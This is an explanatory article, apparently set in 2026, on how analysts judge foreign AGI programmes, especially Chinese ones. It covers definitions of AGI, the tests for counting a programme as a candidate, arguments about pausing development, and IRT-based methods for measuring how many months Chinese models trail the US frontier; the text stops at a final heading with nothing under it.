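# Assessing foreign AGI programmes: how analysts judge China and other candidates

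## What an AGI programme is and who assesses foreign ones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI programme is an organised effort to build it, whether by a state, a company or a looser group. Companies run the best-known programmes: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Governments and researchers try to work out how capable foreign programmes are, because a country that builds AGI first, or soon after the first, may gain a large economic and military advantage. Which programmes count as foreign depends on the assessor, and for an official in Brussels both the American and the Chinese ones do. Most published assessments come from the United States and Britain, so they usually cover Chinese programmes.

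### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how much a system must be able to do. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, requires it to match or exceed humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI at or above the human level in "all cognitive areas". The most demanding definition is in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on the security side of trade with China. Under that definition, AGI would also have to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

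An AI system could meet a definition of AGI based on "most" years before it met one based on "every", because models are much better at some tasks than others. Negele and colleagues described models of late 2025 that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematics Olympiad, while one of the best could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a system with similarly uneven abilities could do most paid desk work long before it met the Commission's standard. Two analysts with the same evidence about a Chinese company may therefore give different dates for when it will reach AGI, only because they define the term differently. For this reason, some researchers prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers to the technology's effect on society without specifying exactly what the system can do.

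In 2026 the US federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, though some experts consider the phrase more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The term is confusing because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. In a US document, an adversary's "SI systems" refers to ordinary foreign AI and does not imply AGI.

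### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier is the capability of the best AI models in the world at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near it. Work on such a model starts with pretraining, in which engineers have a neural network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Over weeks or months, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Pretraining needs many thousands of advanced chips in tightly connected clusters, enough electricity to run and cool them, and more text than most organisations could collect and clean.

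The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a fault in a program. An automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage needs tasks with answers that a machine can check, and companies pay skilled people to write them. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and developers can spread this work over more scattered chips than pretraining allows.

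Researchers meanwhile test ideas on small models before trying them on a large one. Together, these experiments can use more computing than the final training run, and they depend heavily on a small pool of experienced people. Once the model is ready, the company serves it to users. Every answer takes chips and power, and the revenue helps to pay for the next model. A developer with too few chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research, although the two overlap because developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments.

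Analysts often reduce all this to three inputs, which are computing power (or "compute"), data and algorithms. Negele and colleagues use these three to ask whether anything is likely to block progress towards AGI. To assess Europe's chances, they add capital, energy, elite talent and the adoption of AI by businesses. Some of these inputs are easier to observe from abroad than others. A large data centre is visible in satellite images and uses a lot of power, whereas a better training method may leave no outside trace until a model appears.

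Some developers release a model with open weights, which means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download, inspect, adapt and run it. A later ban cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, as a former State Department official pointed out in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion piece of August 2026. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing it illicitly with its model Claude, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Export controls legally limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries or firms. The US government uses them mainly to restrict China's supply of chips, though in mid-2026 it also applied them to two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos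 5.

### Who makes the assessments

The US government's main public assessor is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It published its evaluations of Chinese models as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it was renamed, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The mandate on that page covers the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, as NIST noted when it released its findings on DeepSeek. CAISI had issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, according to the former official in Just Security.

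CAISI sees more of some programmes than of others. Developers that cooperate with it often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST. Its published work on Chinese companies covers models they have released. CAISI is also not disinterested, because its mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and working for US dominance of international standards. Its scores may still be accurate, but readers in other countries have a reason to check the methods. Politics can also affect which results reach the public. The former official saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

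Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from the institute, which tested it jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. UK AISI also tracks how far open-weight models in general trail the frontier on such tasks, using tests that include simulated networks for a model to attack.

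Intelligence agencies can use intercepted messages and human sources, which the testing institutes cannot, but they publish few of their conclusions. In June 2026, however, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer, and faster, than the agencies had anticipated.

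Outside government, the research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of chips, training runs and model scores. RAND, an American policy institute with long ties to the Pentagon, studies both the technology and its strategic effects. University centres also do this work, including Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translates Chinese policy documents. Public material has limits even for careful researchers. Negele and colleagues drew on about 300 sources for their study of Europe's readiness but confined their core review to publications in English. That may be enough for their subject, but it would be a serious handicap in judging what Chinese leaders intend.

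The AI companies know the most about the frontier, but they have a financial interest in how foreign programmes are judged. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a "significant information asymmetry" between industry and government, because competing companies keep much of their knowledge secret. Anthropic's distillation charge, for example, concerns traffic on its own service, which outsiders cannot inspect. A laboratory that warns of a close Chinese rival also strengthens the case for controls that would hold the rival back. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the worry about Chinese models and argued that people should use excellent open ones. Company evidence may be the best available on a given point, but it needs a second source.

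### Official requests for an answer

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would receive authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The word "racing" implies that a rival is also pursuing AGI, but the recommendation includes no evidence on whether China was.

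Congress left the question more open in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets policy for the US military. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, took effect in December 2025. It required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must assess the paths that adversaries may take in AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI, which leaves room for it to find that a rival is not pursuing AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and develop defences against an adversary's use of it. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority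 ends on December 31, 2027.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that the act does not define AGI. Lawfare itself defines AGI as AI that could automate most of the job functions that now require human thinking. If the committee adopts the Commission's definition instead, it could report that a rival is far from AGI even though the rival is close under Lawfare's definition.

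In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Pentagon about AI competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks recalled that DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise, and asked which Chinese companies, scientists and compute providers matter most, how well the Pentagon can predict a Chinese model's capabilities before release, and what information would sharpen its estimate of the gap. He also asked how China's leaders think about AGI, whether AI that improves AI could give one side a lasting lead, and how well the United States could detect a secret data centre. In June, an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon.

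European leaders have also begun to ask about AGI. Negele and colleagues quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. The study found that European governments had limited awareness of progress in frontier AI, and it urged her to commission a report on preparing for AGI.

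### Decisions that depend on the assessment

Export controls are the policy most directly at stake. A small gap between American and Chinese models can support opposite conclusions about them. Some may conclude that the controls have failed and merely cost American firms sales. The former official in Just Security concludes that Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models, and that Congress should close those routes. Two bills pending in August 2026, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, would tighten chip export rules. A government has to know why the gap is small to choose between these conclusions.

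The gap also limits how long defenders have to prepare. If a rival will have today's best hacking ability in eight months, hospitals and banks have roughly that long to repair the weaknesses the rival could exploit. Governments must also decide how much to spend on guarding their own country's models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. The 2026 defence act accordingly requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on preventing such theft.

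Whether to slow down is a harder decision, and it depends on how much time a leader can lose without falling behind. Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers what safeguards a US government AGI project would need, wants the project's leaders to keep the option of a halt in case they cannot make the systems safe. The plan includes a division that tracks adversaries' progress. A six-month halt might do little harm to a developer two years ahead, but it could erase a three-month lead. This comparison assumes that the follower keeps its pace during the halt, which is doubtful if it has been learning from the leader's models.

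A treaty would require each side to judge both the other's position and its honesty. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes research on verification, including controls built into chips. Xi Jinping made an offer of cooperation in July 2026, when he called for "a symphony of international cooperation" on AI and promised to work with developing regions through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the new body as a perceived rival to US-led efforts. A country that is behind has more to gain from a shared limit than one that is ahead, so an estimate of China's position also helps analysts judge how much such an offer is worth.

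### The position in December 2026

American companies lead at the frontier of AI. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three US companies there against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best US models by some months. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, though short of the US frontier, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November. These figures cover only public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Chinese developers may have some too. Alex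 Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios in June that it was quite possible they "have things privately that are really, really good".

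## Deciding which programmes count as candidates

A candidate is a programme that could plausibly build AGI first, or so soon after the first that it changes what others do. Analysts sometimes say such a programme is on the "critical path" to AGI. The phrase comes from project planning and needs some care when applied to a race.

### Two meanings of the critical path

Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s. To use it, a planner lists every task in a project, how long each one takes and which tasks must wait for others. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Congress's audit office, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of tasks. The length of this path determines the earliest date the project can finish. Other tasks have "float", the time they can slip before the finish date moves.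 If the walls of a house take ten weeks to build and the windows take six weeks to arrive, the windows can come four weeks late without delaying the house.

AI companies have float too. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks while other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought the true delay would be slightly longer. Most of the six weeks was therefore probably float.

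The first AGI arrives when the fastest programme succeeds, unlike a project, which finishes only when its slowest necessary task is done. Calling a programme "on the critical path" can therefore mean that removing it would delay the first AGI, or that it could itself be first.

Suppose the leading programme would build AGI in January 2030 and a follower would build it that August. Stopping the follower would not delay AGI, while stopping the leader would delay it by at most seven months if the follower kept to its schedule. The delay would be only two months if another company were due to finish in March. The follower is still a candidate, because it would be first if the leader paused, had a serious accident or lost its supply of chips.

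The follower might also be first because the forecasts were wrong. If both forecast dates had independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of a year, the follower would be first about one time in three. The real chance would probably be lower, since a hard technical problem would delay both programmes.

### How much time a pause would gain

In this example the leader could pause for up to seven months without losing its place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) concludes that the United States could begin a pause alone if its lead were large enough, but would need China to join if the lead were small. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a pause proposal from Anthropic would also require American and Chinese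 laboratories to stop together.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. The first figure is a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader had what the follower has now. The second is a forward-looking gap, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a pause, and it is harder to estimate because nobody has seen the follower work without a leader to learn from.

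*America First*, a newsletter essay from 2026, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American models, American companies could slow the whole field without a treaty by slowing down themselves. The essay describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public US models.

Whether a year is enough depends on what the leader needs the time for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A forward-looking gap of one year covers only the lower end of that range. Amodei rejects a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. The exact gap matters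 most to someone who wants a pause of roughly a year, because a one-month pause would be safe under almost any estimate and a ten-year pause would be safe under none.

AI Futures Project points out that China might steal superhuman systems soon after American companies build them. If the leader used a slowdown to fix its security, it could lengthen its effective lead.

### Closeness, means and aim

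Three tests help analysts decide whether a programme is a candidate: how far its models trail the frontier, whether it has the means to continue alone, and whether it aims to build AGI.

A programme passes the closeness test if its best models trail the frontier by less than a chosen number of months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A six-month threshold would have moved China on and off the list as the gap changed, while a 15-month threshold would have kept it on throughout.

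The case for a strict threshold is that progress may become so fast that a follower several months behind no longer matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance partly drove the Biden administration's chip controls. Others doubt such claims. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding its views on the contest on faith. Electricity took decades to change most industries, and if AGI also spreads slowly, a country two years behind may still have time to catch up.

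Aschenbrenner also gives a reason for a loose threshold. Google looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but it was a serious competitor a year and a half after it began to concentrate on the problem. But a loose threshold also lets in programmes that have merely copied someone else's work. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so anyone who downloads one is in a sense four months behind.

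A programme passes the means test if it could train the next generation of models after losing access to other developers' models and chips. It would need enough chips and power of its own, staff who have run large training runs, and a way to produce training data without imitating a stronger model. Closeness to the best models in performance is a poor guide to whether a programme has these. The Next Web (2026) reports a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, although private investors had put about 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China the year before ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). The investment figures exclude state money, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

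A strict means test makes sense if governments can cut a programme off from foreign suppliers. Taken literally, it would also exclude the American companies, since they rely on chips made in Taiwan. A more sensible version counts the chips a programme already controls and those it could make or reliably buy. A loose version assumes that a programme's present access will continue, so it adds companies that rent foreign data centres or distil foreign models. One argument for the loose version is that programmes can get around export controls. Another is that models can be stolen. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the weights of an AGI, in which case it would need enough chips to run the system but not to train it. A third is that AGI might depend on one theoretical discovery that needs few resources, which would make a small, poorly equipped group a candidate.

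A programme most clearly meets the criterion of aim when its leaders say they want AGI and its spending and hiring fit that claim. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), suggest watching behaviour, because laboratories and governments keep much of their work secret. A laboratory that suddenly seeks far more money has probably found a use for it. Opaque state funding for private companies, or a sudden shift towards nationalism in research policy, may mean that a government thinks AGI is within reach.

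A strict aim test requires both the stated goal and matching behaviour. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) judges that Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no meaningful interest in doing so. If that is right, the strict test excludes Europe. A loose test requires only work that would lead towards AGI, whatever its sponsors call it, so it also includes companies that build large general models for advertising or factories.

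How strictly analysts should require a programme to be aiming at AGI depends on how quickly a latecomer could catch up after changing its mind. Levin and Maas describe a "runway", a stage at which the remaining problems are clear enough that a state could solve them within a few years by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They estimated that scale at about $80 billion a year, and thought in 2020 that the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. American private investment in AI is now more than three times their $80 billion figure. Investors may be mistaken, but judging by funding, as Levin and Maas did, the runway looks much closer, which favours a looser requirement.

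### The comparison with nuclear latency

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb but has not chosen to. Japan is the usual example. It has an advanced civil nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium, but its governments have kept to a policy against nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Under the three tests, Japan has the means to build a bomb but not the aim, and other governments still take account of what it could do.

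The comparison works best for physical inputs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens AI chips to uranium because both are scarce and strategically important, and a state that secures the supply can limit what others do. Barnett and Scher also borrow the term "breakout time", the time an actor would need to carry out a forbidden activity after deciding to. For AI, that might be the time a country needs to produce an advanced chip or build a secret data centre. A country with a short breakout time deserves attention even if its leaders have no interest in AGI.

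The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on intentions. A government has to decide to build a bomb, because no company would build one for profit. Companies develop AI because customers pay for it, so a country can move a long way towards AGI without any decision by its leaders. The ability to develop AI is also spread across firms, and some of them may pursue AGI even if their government mainly wants AI for use in factories.

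AI is also far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Anyone who has a model's weights can make another copy for almost nothing, whereas each bomb needs its own fissile material. But a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, while a country that downloads a good model and then stops work will fall behind within months. To maintain latency in AI, a country therefore has to keep investing in chips and staff, and an assessor who credited it with latency two years ago should check again.

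### Country, company or laboratory

An assessor also has to decide whether to test countries or individual programmes. Most published comparisons are between countries, and a country can pass more easily than any of its companies. One company might have the best model, another most of the chips and a third the most experienced researchers. The country would then pass on closeness and means even though no single programme did. That result is fair only if the government could and would make the companies pool their resources.

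The choice of unit also changes the estimated delay. Stopping one American company might gain a few weeks if a domestic competitor were close behind, whereas stopping all of them might gain the year that AI Futures Project estimates. Amodei used both units when he told ChinaTalk, after DeepSeek's rise, that three to five companies in the United States and one in China could make frontier or near-frontier models. For most purposes it is best to test each company first and then consider what its government could combine.

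Some programmes do not belong clearly to one country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is American. Epoch AI gives each developer a country in its tables and lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash under the United States, though an analyst could reasonably credit Britain as well. Classifying programmes by ownership can give a different answer from classifying them by location. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, described a company rule that denies Anthropic's models to any firm majority-owned from a restricted region such as China, wherever it is based. By that standard, DeepMind is American, and a Singapore laboratory with a Chinese majority owner is Chinese.

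Neither label shows who could order a programme to stop. Britain has authority over DeepMind's London offices, and the United States over its parent company. Barnett and Scher ask whether the foreign subsidiaries of American AI companies would make it harder for Washington to shut development down. An assessor can avoid some of this trouble by separately recording who owns the programme, where its staff work and where its chips are.

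### The tests on an invented programme

Tarn is an invented company whose best model is ten months behind the frontier. It has 400 technical staff, 25 of whom have carried out a large training run. It uses computing power equal to 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 20,000 of them at home and 40,000 belonging to an American cloud company. It sells software to factories and has never mentioned AGI, but it has just doubled its research budget. Suppose training a model as good as the leader's current one takes 100,000 H100s for four months, or 400,000 chip-months.

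| Test | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Within 6 months: fails | Within 12 months: passes |
| Means | Can train the model within a year on its home chips: fails (20 months) | Can train it within a year on all its chips: passes (about 7 months) |
| Aim | States AGI as its goal: fails | Does work that leads towards AGI: passes |

Tarn passes all the loose tests but none of the strict ones, so whether it counts as a candidate depends only on which thresholds analysts use. Stopping Tarn would not delay the first AGI, whichever thresholds they use.

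The means figures are more useful, because an analyst can apply them to a decision. They are minimums, since they assume that Tarn needs no chips for experiments or customers and that its first attempt works. If every developer ahead of Tarn paused for six months, it could not catch up even with its rented chips, but a two-year pause would be long enough even without them. Plans for a short pause could therefore leave Tarn out, but plans for a long one would need to include it. The figures also show which changes to watch for. If Tarn added 80,000 chips at home, its cut-off time would fall from 20 months to four. Losing its 25 experienced people could set it back as much, though Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese companies, at least, already have the practical skill and that the key algorithmic ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call.

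### The costs of each kind of error

Wrongly counting a programme as a candidate can start a race. As Barnett and Scher note, the United States began the Manhattan Project partly out of fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany never came close. Levin and Maas expect the same reasoning about AGI, because a state that believes it could sprint will assume that its rival could too. It may then start first even if neither is sure that the technology is ready. The leading state might also give up a pause it could safely have taken. At worst, the mistake could lead to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rival projects that threaten them, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

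Wrongly omitting a programme leaves other countries unprepared for it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before most American analysts expected it. Levin and Maas warn that an authoritarian state could complete a secret sprint to AGI and achieve global dominance if democracies ignored the signs. In less extreme cases, the leading country might pause for a year when an overlooked rival needed only six months to catch up, or sign a treaty that left out a country able to defeat its purpose.

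The harm each of the two errors does depends on the decision, so one list of candidates will not suit every decision. Watching an extra company takes a few analysts' time, which justifies loose thresholds. Sabotage is hard to undo and could start a war, so it would need much stronger evidence. Tarn's ten-month lag and cluster of rented chips make it worth watching, but they would be weak grounds for an attack.

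## Measuring how many months behind a model is

The closeness test requires a figure in months, but benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to AI models, produce only percentages. Analysts therefore combine each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, then work out when the leading country's models reached the follower's current score.

### From test answers to a score for ability

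A simple average of percentages is a poor measure of ability because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek's model 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. On PortBench, which tests how well a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. An evaluator could make the average gap look large or small by changing the mix of tests.

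CAISI uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. An examiner can then compare students who sat different papers, as long as the papers had some questions in common. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. In the version it chose, the chance that a model solves a task is

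p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and two units higher makes it 88%. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because each task has only one number attached to it, its difficulty.

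The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance means odds of 4. Under the one-parameter model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, however hard the task is.

The abilities and difficulties are not known in advance, so analysts usually start with guesses and calculate how probable the recorded successes and failures would be if the guesses were right. A computer then adjusts the guesses to make those results as probable as possible. Suppose model A solves eight of ten equally hard tasks and model B solves five. A's odds of success are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so the best fit puts A's ability 1.39 units above B's, the difference at which σ gives a fourfold ratio of odds.

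Only differences between values on the scale affect the predictions. Adding five units to every ability and every difficulty would leave every predicted probability unchanged, so whoever builds the scale can choose where to put zero.

The measured gap also depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. This keeps a benchmark with thousands of tasks from outweighing one with 50 merely because of its size. It also means that a fifth of the weight goes to mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three listed tests. An evaluator who gave most of the weight to cyber or software engineering would have found a wider gap.

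Finally, CAISI converts abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, but for the odds of solving a task instead of beating an opponent. It multiplies each ability by about 174 and adds a constant. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a 200-point lead roughly triples them.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI's fit for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was between them at 999, and GPT-5.4 mini was just below V4 at 749.

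The 460-point difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were 10^(460/400), or about 14 times as high. The effect on the chance of success depends on the task:

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |

V4 was therefore nearly as reliable as GPT-5.5 on easy work but far less reliable on work that was difficult even for GPT-5.5. A government worried about the hardest tasks would notice the difference, though a company that wants a model to answer routine questions might hardly notice it.

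CAISI's percentages give much smaller ratios than the fourteenfold figure. On PortBench the odds were about 3.5 for GPT-5.5 and 0.8 for V4, a ratio of only about four and a half. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If GPT-5.5 had a 99% chance of solving each of half the tasks on a benchmark and a 10% chance on each of the rest, it would average 54.5%. A model with a fourteenth of its odds on every task would average 44%. The ratio of their overall odds would be only 1.5, because many of the tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the two models. Another reason is that the one-parameter model fits some benchmarks better than others.

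To convert the 460 points into months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date. It then fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the gap in time, which came to roughly eight months.

Comparing release dates directly gives nearly the same answer. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, eight and a half months later. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the margin of error on V4's score equals only about half a month in either direction. If American models had improved half as fast, the same 460-point gap would have put V4 17 months behind.

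The choice of tests matters much more than this statistical error. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked only about two months behind.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) also combines many benchmarks into one scale with a method based on IRT, but it works with a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than its result on each task. It also gives every benchmark two numbers. One is the difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%. The other is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The expected score is

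score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, so it has more influence on the scores of models near its level of difficulty. The fit therefore determines much of the weighting that CAISI sets by hand. Epoch AI still chooses which benchmarks to include, and both methods assume that one number can describe a model's general ability.

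Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using scores from September 1, 2026, it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A one-point deficit therefore means a gap of about 26 days. Models without such training had improved by only six points a year, so the same deficit then meant a gap of two months.

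The ECI gives a result close to CAISI's estimate of eight months. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, a level that Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passed in mid-July 2025, about nine months before V4's release. The two organisations disagree slightly about which Chinese model was best. CAISI called V4 the most capable it had evaluated, while the ECI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, at 151.0, or between seven and eight months behind. The difference between the two ECI scores is smaller than the uncertainty in either.

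### Matching Chinese models to earlier American ones

For its long-run comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI calculates a gap for each day instead of using trend lines. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the most recent leading American model that was no better, counting two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The gap for that day is the time since the American model appeared. Epoch AI's seven-month average is the mean of these daily gaps, which ranged from four to 14 months.

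The largest gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. The series runs only to December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released almost eight months earlier.

A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. An estimate made on the day of a big Chinese release therefore measures the gap at its smallest. American releases usually don't affect it. If OpenAI released a far stronger model tomorrow, the date on which American models reached China's present level would not change. The backward-looking gap can therefore stay at six months while the leader moves a long way ahead.

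Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September scores extends the series. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, scores 157.3. The latest American leader it matches is GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.2 and was released on February 5. The gap was therefore 5.3 months when K3 appeared. No Chinese model had beaten K3's score by September 1, so by then the gap had grown to 6.8 months, almost exactly the long-run average.

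These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch AI's trend line passed the lower score in December 2025 and the higher one in April 2026, so K3 could have been three to seven months behind at its release, even if the trend line were exactly right.

The estimated gap also depends on the rule for calling two models equal. Epoch AI's figure of four months for open-weight models in early 2026 uses a generous rule. Researchers repeatedly draw random samples from the benchmark results and recalculate every score, a procedure called bootstrapping. They count an open model as caught up if it beats the earlier closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average gap rose to six months. The same models trailed by eight points on average, which at 14 points a year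 is nearly seven months. Since almost all leading Chinese models have open weights, similar choices affect estimates for China. Mozilla also puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Epoch AI says its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because the leading American companies do not always release their best models.

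### Six gaps for one model

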